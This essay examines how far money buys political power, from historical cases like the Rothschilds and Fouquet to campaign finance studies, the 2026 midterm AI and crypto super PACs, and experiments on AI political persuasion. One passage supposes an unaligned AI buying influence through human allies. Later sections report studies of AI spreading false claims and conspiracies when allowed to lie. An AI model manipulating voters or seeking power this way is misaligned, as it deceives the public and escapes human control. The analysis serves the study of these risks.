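Where rank was not openly for sale, rich families could still work towards it, and marriage was the fastest method. In 1895 the American heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt married the Duke of Marlborough, who received $2.5 million in railway stock. The marriage made her a duchess, and her elder son later inherited the dukedom, but her father gained no title of his own.

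The Peels took a slower route. The first Sir Robert Peel made a fortune in cotton, bought an estate at Tamworth that gave him influence over the local election, and entered Parliament for the town in 1790. He became a baronet ten years later. He sent his eldest son, also Robert, to Harrow and Oxford, and in 1809 secured him a parliamentary seat at Cashel in Ireland, which had about two dozen voters. The son became prime minister in 1834. His father's money had paid for his education and first seat, but he had to earn his party's confidence during the 25 years after he entered Parliament.

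Patronage of the arts brought a different kind of standing. The French tax farmers, financiers who collected taxes for the crown under contract, paid for much of the best music and furniture in eighteenth-century Paris. Their taste won them admirers, but most people still hated them as tax collectors. In May 1794 the revolutionary government guillotined 28 of them in one day, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

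### The Rothschilds in Britain

Nathan Mayer Rothschild came to England from Frankfurt in about 1799 to trade in textiles and became the most important banker in London. He helped pay for Wellington's campaigns against Napoleon. Despite his wealth, he could not sit in Parliament, because members had to swear an oath "on the true faith of a Christian" and he was Jewish.

In 1847 voters in the City of London elected Nathan's son Lionel to the House of Commons. That year his bank helped raise a loan of £8 million for famine relief in Ireland, and his brother Anthony became a baronet. The Crown could grant a baronetcy without asking Parliament, but Lionel could not take his seat without swearing a Christian oath, which he refused to do. The Commons repeatedly voted to change the oath, the Lords refused, and the City's voters kept re-electing him. In July 1858 a compromise allowed each House to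 set its own oath, and Lionel took his seat eleven years after first winning it. He sat for most of the next sixteen years and apparently never made a speech.

The peerage took longer still. William Gladstone, then prime minister, proposed one for Lionel in 1869. Queen Victoria refused, partly because he was a Jew and partly because she thought a fortune made from foreign loans and speculation was little better than one made by gambling. In 1875 Lionel lent the government £4 million at short notice to buy shares in the Suez Canal. He died in 1879 without a British title. In 1885 Victoria made his son Nathaniel a peer, about 86 years after the family arrived.

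It is hard to say how much of this the money achieved. It paid for election campaigns and made Lionel difficult for ministers to ignore. But Parliament changed the oath because his supporters had spent years winning votes there, and the change applied to poorer Jews as well.

### Wealth without protection

Didius Julianus, a rich senator, bought the Roman throne in 193 and held it for 66 days. On 28 March the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected the emperor, murdered Pertinax and offered his throne to the highest bidder. Julianus won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces, against a rival's 20,000, and the Senate confirmed him the same day. But the guard could sell him only control of the palace. Crowds in Rome threw stones at him, and generals who commanded the legions in the provinces refused to accept him. One of them, Septimius Severus, marched on the city. The guardsmen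 deserted Julianus, the Senate condemned him, and a soldier killed him.

In 1650 Nicolas Fouquet bought the post of attorney general at the Parlement of Paris, which entitled him to a trial before the Parlement, where the judges were his colleagues. Three years later he also took charge of the royal finances. In the summer of 1661 he sold the post of attorney general, reportedly for 1.4 million livres. On 17 August he gave a magnificent party for Louis XIV at his new château, and less than three weeks later the king had him arrested. A special court tried him for embezzlement and, after three years, voted to banish him. Louis changed the sentence to life imprisonment, and Fouquet died in a fortress in 1680. He might have fallen anyway, but by selling the post he had given up his best legal protection shortly before he needed it.

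In Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, merchants ranked lowest in the official social order. By the eighteenth century many lords and samurai owed them large sums, but this gave the merchants little power over their debtors. In 1705 the government seized the fortune of the Yodoya family of Osaka, on the grounds that they lived too grandly for merchants. In 1789 it cancelled many of the debts that the shogun's retainers owed to rice brokers.

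Wealthy commoners could sometimes cross even this barrier. Lords who needed loans sometimes let a merchant use a surname and wear swords, which were marks of samurai status. A poor samurai could also sell his family's position by adopting the buyer's son. Katsu Kaishu, who negotiated the surrender of the shogun's capital in 1868, was the great-grandson of a blind moneylender who had bought samurai rank for his son.

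### What the numbers show

Rich people have long been more likely to hold office, but they have also had better schooling and more useful relatives. To separate the effect of money, researchers have looked for people who became richer by chance. The state of Georgia gave away land by lottery in the early nineteenth century, so winners and losers should have been alike beforehand. In a study summarised in *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship* (2022), Poulos followed entrants in the lotteries of 1805 and 1807 and found that winning had no effect on whether a man ran for or held office. For men in the middle of the wealth range, a prize in 1805 added about $170 to their wealth in 1820, measured by the value of the people they enslaved. Bleakley and Ferrie traced entrants in the 1832 lottery and found no effect on the literacy or occupational standing of winners' descendants.

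These results are good evidence about modest windfalls but provide little evidence about a fortune like the Peels', because a few hundred dollars could not buy an estate and the votes that came with it.

Other researchers have used surnames to follow families across centuries. Barone and Mocetti, in *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2021), compared the average earnings of people with the same surname in Florence in 1427 and 2011. If people with a surname earned 10% more in 1427, those with the same surname earned about 0.4% more in 2011. This is small, but if each generation had kept half of its parents' advantage, less than a millionth would have remained after twenty generations. Clark and Cummins, in *Surnames and Social Mobility in England, 1170–2012* (2014), tracked rare surnames among students at Oxford and Cambridge, and estimated that families kept at least 70% of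 their relative status from one generation to the next. Critics argue that people with the same surname may also share a region or religion, which would make family advantage look more durable than it is. Neither study can show how much of the advantage was money.

Missing records probably make wealth look more powerful than it was. We know about the Peels and the Rothschilds because they succeeded, while a cotton merchant who bought land, failed to win a seat and went bankrupt may survive only as a name in a court register. British colonels who turned away rich applicants had little reason to record it. Even a careful study such as *Amnesty Policy and Elite Persistence in the Postbellum South* (2021), which follows wealthy Southerners through the American Civil War, has 1870 wealth figures for only 1,612 of the 5,194 slaveholders in its 1860 sample. If ruined families were harder to trace,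 those figures make slaveholders look more resilient than they were. The lottery studies have less of this problem because the lists of entrants existed before anyone had won.

Within one lifetime, a rich man could reliably buy a position somewhat below the top if the government was selling. He could become a judge, a lieutenant-colonel or a baronet, but he usually needed a ruler's favour or long service to go further. His children and grandchildren had better chances because they grew up with the schooling and connections he had lacked. Their rise still depended on the family keeping its money and on the state honouring what it had sold. We know much less about the families for which either condition failed.

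## What money buys in elections and in policy

Modern democracies let people spend money on advertisements, canvassers, lobbyists and donations to candidates, though they forbid buying votes and do not sell judgeships or regiments. Spenders may want votes for a candidate, a meeting with an official or a change in the law, and these have very different prices. A company may help elect a senator and never get a meeting, or meet twenty senators and still lose the vote on its bill. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where campaigns are among the most expensive in the world.

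### Why the winner usually has more money

The candidate who spends more usually wins, but this is poor evidence that spending caused the win, because donors like to back winners. A senator who is 20 points ahead attracts money from companies that want her goodwill, and she would have won without it. Comparing spending with results can also understate the effect of money. Incumbents in danger of losing raise more than safe ones, so incumbents who spend heavily can do worse than those who spend little.

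In a simple comparison of counties in the presidential elections from 2000 to 2016, a candidate who aired 100 more television advertisements than the opponent in the last two months got about 0.16 percentage points more of the vote. Much of that gap exists because campaigns advertise where they already expect to do well.

A better method compares neighbouring counties on either side of a border between media markets, the areas into which American television is divided. Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania, for example, are next to each other and largely rural, and Mitt Romney won about 58% of the vote in both in 2012. One gets its television from Pittsburgh and the other from Johnstown and Altoona, so their residents can see different numbers of political advertisements. Campaigns buy airtime to reach the cities and hardly think about the counties at the edge. Researchers can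 therefore check whether the county with more advertisements for a candidate moved further towards that candidate than its neighbour did. Across the country, they found that 100 extra advertisements gained a candidate about 0.02 points, roughly a ninth of the first figure.

### How many votes a campaign can win

Experiments choose at random which voters a campaign contacts, so donors' habits cannot distort the result. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on the mail, phone calls, visits and advertisements of real campaigns. The average gain from contacting voters in the last two months before a general election was 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess is that contact persuades one voter in 800, which they treat as zero, and the highest figure they think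 the evidence allows is one in 175.

They then ran nine new studies with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door. The average effect was again zero, even though the canvassers talked to voters face to face and most of the voters had no such visit from anyone else. Opposing campaigning can't have cancelled out the effect here, because the other side did not know which voters the experimenters had chosen to contact and so could not target them in response.

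Kalla and Broockman think that by election day most voters have heard all they want to know and rely on the party label for the rest. Their other results fit this explanation. On ballot measures, where the choices carry no party label, campaign contact won about 3.2 points. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, the average effect was 4.5 points, though the confidence interval includes zero.

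They found two exceptions in general elections. Campaigns that contacted voters more than two months ahead often changed their minds, but the effect had disappeared when researchers surveyed them again later. The second, more useful exception occurred when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing side put unusual effort into finding voters who would object to them. Working America, for example, ran experiments early in the race to learn which kinds of voter responded, then concentrated on those voters. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. Only a campaign with a lot of money and skill can do this, and it finds such voters only in some elections.

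Their collection included only two experiments on television in the last two months of a general election. The comparison of neighbouring counties fills much of that gap, because it covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, from president down to state treasurer. The table below gives the vote gains for a candidate who airs more advertisements than the opponent. The third column converts these gains into votes, assuming that a million people in the area vote.

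| Office | Gain in vote share per 100 extra advertisements | Votes per extra advertisement | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 points | 2 | $365 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 points | 4–6 | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points | 6–9 | $125 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 points | 8–9 | – |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points | 19–26 | – |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points | 34–35 | – |

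A House district has far fewer than a million voters, so an extra advertisement there wins perhaps two or three votes. An advertisement is two to four times as effective in races for governor and Congress as in a presidential race, and 10 to 19 times as effective in races for lesser state offices. At these prices, a $2 million advantage in a Senate race wins about 10,000 votes, enough to have changed the result in several recent contests.

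These results conflict less with Kalla and Broockman's than they seem to. Going from one of the largest advertising disadvantages in the data to an equally large advantage moved the presidential vote by only about half a point, which is within Kalla and Broockman's margin of error. A campaign that reaches five million people can win thousands of votes with an effect too small for most experiments to detect. The pattern across offices also supports Kalla and Broockman's explanation. In one set of surveys, nearly half the respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, and advertising changed people's opinions most where they knew least. A dollar therefore buys the most votes in races that few people follow.

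European studies offer more evidence that campaigning works. In *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (2018), the economist Vincent Pons describes an experiment in François Hollande's 2012 campaign for the French presidency, in which volunteers knocked on five million doors. Pons chose at random which precincts they would visit, so he could measure the effect from official results instead of surveys. The visits did not raise turnout, but they won Hollande votes and accounted for about a quarter of his winning margin. Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, in *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (2022), studied French and British parliamentary elections from 1993 to 2017 and found that candidates who spent more per voter gained votes in both countries, though extreme parties gained much less from their spending than mainstream ones. Pack, in *Does political campaigning make a difference to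 election results?*, also mentions British research in which local campaigning had an effect. Campaigning may have more effect in France and Britain because both countries cap spending and ban paid political advertising on television, so a visit or a leaflet has less to compete with.

Campaigns can also pay to find out which of their advertisements work. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning organisations tested 617 advertisements on samples of voters. Immediately after watching, viewers were between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points more likely to support the candidate, depending on the year and office, and advertisements were often 50% more or less effective than average. Nobody could reliably tell in advance which ones would work well. Negative advertisements, emotional ones and ones with new facts each did well in some elections but not in others.

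This makes testing valuable. If the effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the average, and the tests are perfectly accurate, the best of ten advertisements will be about 1.8 times as persuasive as a typical one. AI makes it cheap to produce a hundred, and the best of those will be about 2.3 times as persuasive. Real tests are less accurate, so the gains are smaller. A rich campaign gains more from testing than a poor one because it will show the winning advertisement to more people.

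Advertising is also easy to copy, as the strategy-stealing assumption requires. All the figures in the table depend on one side airing more ads than the other, and a rival with the same budget can usually buy the same airtime. If an unaligned AI's only political strategy were buying television ads through human allies, people with 99% of the world's money could easily outspend it.

### Meetings with officials

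An official's time is scarce, so meeting with a donor leaves less of it for everyone else. Studies of donors' access have the same problem as studies of elections, because people give money to politicians who already agree with them and would probably have met them anyway.

Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* by working with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation. In the summer of 2013, CREDO asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet about a dozen of its local supporters and discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters had given money to political campaigns, but only a randomly chosen third of the offices received an email calling the supporters "local campaign donors". The other offices received almost the same email, with the phrase "local constituents" instead.

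About half of the offices in each group offered a meeting of some kind. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5%), compared with three of the 127 that did not know (2.4%). A gap this large would have been very unlikely if the word "donors" had made no difference, although the exact ratio is uncertain with so few of these meetings.

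The emails did not say that the supporters had given to the politician they wanted to see. So a modest donation to one candidate may help a donor get meetings with many other politicians, whose staff hope for a donation to their own campaign or fear one to an opponent. Some offices may instead have taken the word "donors" as a sign that CREDO cared more about this bill. Either way, a group whose members cannot afford to donate could not have described them as donors.

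Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested how municipalities in five US states responded to freedom-of-information requests, and found no evidence that donors had better access. Towns are legally required to answer such requests, while members of Congress can choose whom to meet, so money may buy less access where officials have to follow a rule.

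Better access also does not necessarily change policy. Only nine of the 191 representatives signed up to support CREDO's bill during the experiment, and the share who did was the same in both groups. With so few sign-ups, the experiment could have missed a real effect of the meetings.

### Why companies spend so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much the government could hand out. Thirty years later, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) found the question just as puzzling in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Defence companies and their staff gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought about $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry. By one estimate, $192,000 in donations from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5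 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar given.

If such bargains were available, companies should have rushed to buy them. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC), the kind of fund through which companies and unions gave to candidates. Only 4% of PAC donations came near the limit of $10,000 per candidate over two years.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that the bargains mostly do not exist. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make politicians less supportive. They also analyzed how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, from 1978 to 1994. In a standard comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with at most two more points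 on a 100-point scale, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican added more than 30. When they tracked whether the same politicians' votes changed as the donations they received changed, the effect of money disappeared.

On their account, most donors give for the same reasons people give to charity. About 21 million Americans donated in the 2000 elections, and the average gift was $115, too little for anyone to expect it to buy a law. Even top executives at 12 large corporations gave only about 0.05% of their pay.

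This explains small donors better than it explains today's largest ones. The Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision let independent groups spend without limit on elections, and a person who gives $25 million to such a group probably has different reasons from someone who gives $115. The studies also count floor votes in Congress, the most public part of lawmaking. A company may want only one clause in a long bill, or want to keep a bill that would hurt it from reaching a vote, and it could get either without changing anyone's recorded vote.

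Baumgartner and colleagues, in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), followed 98 issues that groups lobbied on in Washington over four years and found almost no relation between a side's resources and its success. On most of the issues, policy did not change at all. They point out that existing policy already reflects the power of the groups that shaped it, so a wealthy industry can do well because policy stays the same. A study comparing lobbying resources with wins would then miss much of what the industry's money had bought in earlier decades.

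Small effects can also be worth paying for. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Karam Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying changed an energy bill's chance of becoming law very slightly, but that the average return was over 130% because the bills were worth so much to the companies. For example, a firm that spends $1 million to raise the chance of a $1 billion benefit by a quarter of a percentage point gets back $2.5 million on average, though the outcome will nearly always be the same as if it had spent nothing.

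Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied inequality in general rather than particular payments. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, then checked whether the government made the change within four years. Once they accounted for what the affluent and organised interest groups wanted, what average citizens wanted had almost no effect on policy.

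Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but critics found problems with the result. The two income groups usually wanted the same things, so it is hard to tell whose wishes counted. Omar Bashir argued that the statistical method would make middle-income people look powerless even if they had considerable influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) examined the policies on which majorities of the two groups disagreed, about a tenth of the total. The rich got their way on 53% of them and the middle on 47%. Donations need not be the cause of this small advantage, since politicians are mostly well off themselves and may agree with people like them.

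### The 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 midterm elections, super PACs funded by the crypto and AI industries spent about $250 million on races for Congress. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the largest crypto network, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to supporting candidates who lost.

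Crypto groups had their most expensive defeat in Ohio. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, had taken credit when Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, lost his Senate seat there in 2024. When he ran for the state's other seat in 2026, crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him, but he won.

Fairshake's spokesman summarised the results more favourably, saying that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White replies that the network padded this record by giving fairly small amounts to candidates who were certain to win. The criticism seems right, because a group that sent $1 to each of the 74 favourites would have had the same perfect record with them.

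But the defeats are weak evidence that the money was useless. A group with a 50% chance of winning each of 18 races would win 10 or more about 41% of the time. If the spending had raised that chance to 60%, a large effect, the group would have won about 11 on average. Eighteen races are too few to distinguish these two cases. Fairshake also chose its races, so they may have been unusually hard or easy, and its opponents could spend money in response.

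The national mood matters too. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes election night as a sweeping win for the Democrats, and Brown's opponent, Jon Husted, was a Republican. At the earlier estimate of $200 per vote in a Senate race, $64 million would buy 320,000 votes, but only if the other side did not respond and the last million dollars worked as well as the first. Husted might have lost by more without the money. For the same reason, Brown's defeat in 2024 did not prove that Fairshake had beaten him.

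AI companies and their investors funded two rival super PAC networks. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards.

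The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped to write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may have gained little in policy by helping to defeat Bores.

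By the autumn, AI's unpopularity had become a problem for the groups, because money from a disliked industry can cost a candidate votes if people notice where it comes from. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

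Public First called the results a crushing blow to the AI industry's campaign against regulation, but most of the Republicans whom either network supported had lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The crypto groups had more success in primaries. White counts $48.5 million spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. This fits Kalla and Broockman's account, since primary voters cannot rely on a party label. The evidence is still weak, because the groups chose these races too.

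### Spending as a threat

A group can also influence politicians with money that it never spends. For example, a senator may drop a bill because a rich group might otherwise pay for her opponent's campaign. Kalla and Broockman say that scholars who count only donations are like police who study robbery by looking only at cases in which the robber fired the gun, even though most victims hand over their wallets before that.

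Chamon and Kaplan, in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), use this idea to answer Tullock's question. Suppose a group has $50 million and wants the support of 100 legislators. It promises to spend the whole sum against anyone who votes the wrong way. Each legislator who considers rebelling alone faces a $50 million campaign, so all 100 may give in, and the group keeps its money. A researcher who compared the group's spending with the legislators' votes would find no spending and conclude the group had no influence.

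The threat is cheap only while the legislators act separately. If all 100 rebelled together, the group would have only $500,000 to spend against each of them. Legislators who trusted one another enough to rebel together could therefore resist a threat that any one of them would fear alone. A rival group could also weaken the threat by promising to match whatever the first group spends, if it had as much money and the legislators believed the promise.

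Sledge gives a similar account of Fairshake's method, which was to build up a huge fund, punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and give money to friends in both parties. Its leverage depended on a reputation for ending careers, which Brown's defeat in 2024 strengthened whether or not the money caused it. White thinks Brown's return has made lawmakers much less afraid. That is plausible, but a politician who expects to survive a $64 million campaign may still prefer to avoid one, since she would have to spend months raising money to answer it. The crypto groups also have nearly $90 million left to threaten lawmakers with at the next election, since by Grigera Naón's figures they spent a little over $170 million of roughly $260 million.

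## How far conversation with AI changes political views

An AI system can answer each voter's objections, unlike a television advertisement, and can hold thousands of conversations at once, unlike a human canvasser. Money spent on advertising has been poor at buying political support, but money spent on compute could do better if these conversations persuade people.

Most experiments on this question have a similar design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchange text messages with an AI instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A 10-point difference between the groups may reflect many people each moving a little, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

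### What makes an AI more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted participants' views by an average of 9.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found smaller effects of 2.5 to 4 points, and no advantage for conversation over one generic message. Their experiments were smaller, so they may have missed a difference.

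Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training, the training a developer gives a model after its main training on text. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

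Giving the AI personal information about the listener, which many researchers had worried about, added only 0.4 points. Instructions mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points. But when Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, told four models to use facts, three became slightly more persuasive, while GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7.

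More compute makes a model somewhat more persuasive, but the right training and instructions have a larger effect, and a small group can afford them. This supports the strategy-stealing assumption, because humans can copy the method. It also means that safeguards in commercial models will not stop someone who runs an open model.

### Advertisements and human experts

Chen, Kalla and Le also compared AI with ordinary political advertising. Their two experiments, with 19,145 people in total, measured the share who supported a policy immediately afterwards. In the first, conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with an unrelated video. A video of up to a minute with a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. AI raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points and a video raised it by 5.9,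 but Chen and colleagues took the video figure from an earlier study and adjusted it to match their own sample.

Real television advertisements move far fewer than 13.5 people in a hundred, so surveys like this one must greatly overstate what happens at home. The ratio between the effects of conversation and video is probably more reliable than the size of either effect. On these figures, a conversation about college fees was about 1.5 times as persuasive as a video, and a conversation about the minimum wage was about 2.3 times as persuasive.

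In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had prepared for the task and could win up to £1,000. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
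|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and their coaching included seeing what the AI would have written in their place. The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The result may not apply to speech, or to people who already know and trust each other.

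Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Votes and petitions

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland by comparing people who talked to an AI supporting one candidate with people who talked to one supporting the opponent. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and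 2020.

Fewer people changed their vote. The share who said they would vote for a candidate differed by 2 to 3 points in the United States depending on which candidate the AI supported, compared with 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. American voters may have been harder to persuade because they already knew so much about Harris and Trump, which would fit what Kalla and Broockman found about ordinary campaigning.

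Among the Americans, slightly more than a third of each person's change in candidate preference remained over a month later. That estimate depends on comparing each person's earlier and later answers. When Lin and colleagues compared only the two groups' answers at the follow-up, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 people in the UK talked to an AI about a real petition or, in the control group, about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Signing took only a name and an email address, and the researchers measured it immediately afterwards.

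The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change people's views but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A campaign could therefore benefit considerably from AI by prompting its own supporters to act, even if it changed no one's mind.

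### Getting voters to listen

Researchers paid participants in these experiments, usually around £12 an hour in the British studies. A campaign has to find voters who will talk about politics for ten minutes unpaid. Suppose instead that it paid Americans $15 an hour to spend eight minutes with its chatbot, or $2 each, and that the law allowed this. The pro-Harris AI made people about 2 points more likely than before the conversation to say they would vote for her. The campaign would therefore need 50 conversations, or $100, for each vote, and about $300 if only a third of the effect lasted. Television costs about $365 per vote in a presidential race. Nearly all of the chatbot's cost would be payments to voters, which cheaper compute would not reduce.

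Voters may also dislike campaigns using AI to talk to them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to imagine contact from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Some read that they would talk to a human, and others to an AI chatbot. On seven-point scales, the AI group rated the contact nearly 0.6 points less acceptable than the human group did and judged the organisation behind it about half a point more harshly. The AI group also felt more inclined to avoid campaigns in future, but was just as willing to take part.

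Openly trying to persuade people, rather than inform them, brought a separate penalty. People felt more strongly, by 0.8 or 0.9 points, that the campaign threatened their freedom to decide. Neither penalty made the other worse, and in the UK the two partly overlapped. All of these answers are about an imagined conversation, and people who enjoy a real one may be more forgiving.

Opponents can respond by accusing the chatbot of political bias. ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Opponents can also use the same AI. Lin and colleagues found that models could argue effectively for either candidate, so two equally funded campaigns might largely cancel each other out. Power could then pass to the companies that build the models, according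 to the study of expert persuaders, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

Some campaigns have reportedly started using AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by the broadcaster NPR and a case study, published by a company called Convos, of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. To learn how many votes these conversations win, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters its AI contacts, as researchers have done with canvassing.

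### Whether lying helps

In the 2025 study of 707 issues, the methods that made AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, but about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

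But the false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. An AI that makes 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims add persuasion by telling one model to use made-up information. It became 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Better evidence comes from comparing conversations with the same number of claims. Those with more false claims were not more persuasive. Training a model on earlier successful conversations also made its claims more accurate without making it less persuasive.

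The election results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find* reports that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. These chatbots won over somewhat fewer voters than those supporting the opposing candidates in the United States and Poland, and slightly more in Canada.

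A false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one, because listeners rarely notice the difference. In the study of expert persuaders, people whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied. Lying therefore helps mainly when there are too few true claims to make. The most persuasive combinations averaged 22 claims, of which about 6.6 were inaccurate. At 0.3 points per claim, an honest AI that left those out would lose about 2 of its 15.9 points. If it could replace them with true claims, it might lose nothing.

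Honesty costs much more when the facts are against the speaker. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. With permission to lie, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0, which was not significantly different from before. (These are changes from people's own earlier ratings, and the two versions had separately recruited participants.)

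Part of the drop happened because GPT-4o refused to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. When it complied, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, mostly by presenting true facts in a misleading way. A fully honest AI would not mislead people this way either, so its effect would be even smaller.

In a contest over one of these theories, though, the honest AI would argue against it. The lying AI gains 11.9 points for the false belief, and the honest one gains 11.0 for the true one. If each side's share of support depends on its resources multiplied by its effectiveness, the lying AI with 1% of the resources would win about 1.1% of the support. Honesty becomes a serious handicap only if people want their AI to defend something the facts do not support. Many political disputes are mainly about values, and in those both sides can find plenty of true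 things to say.

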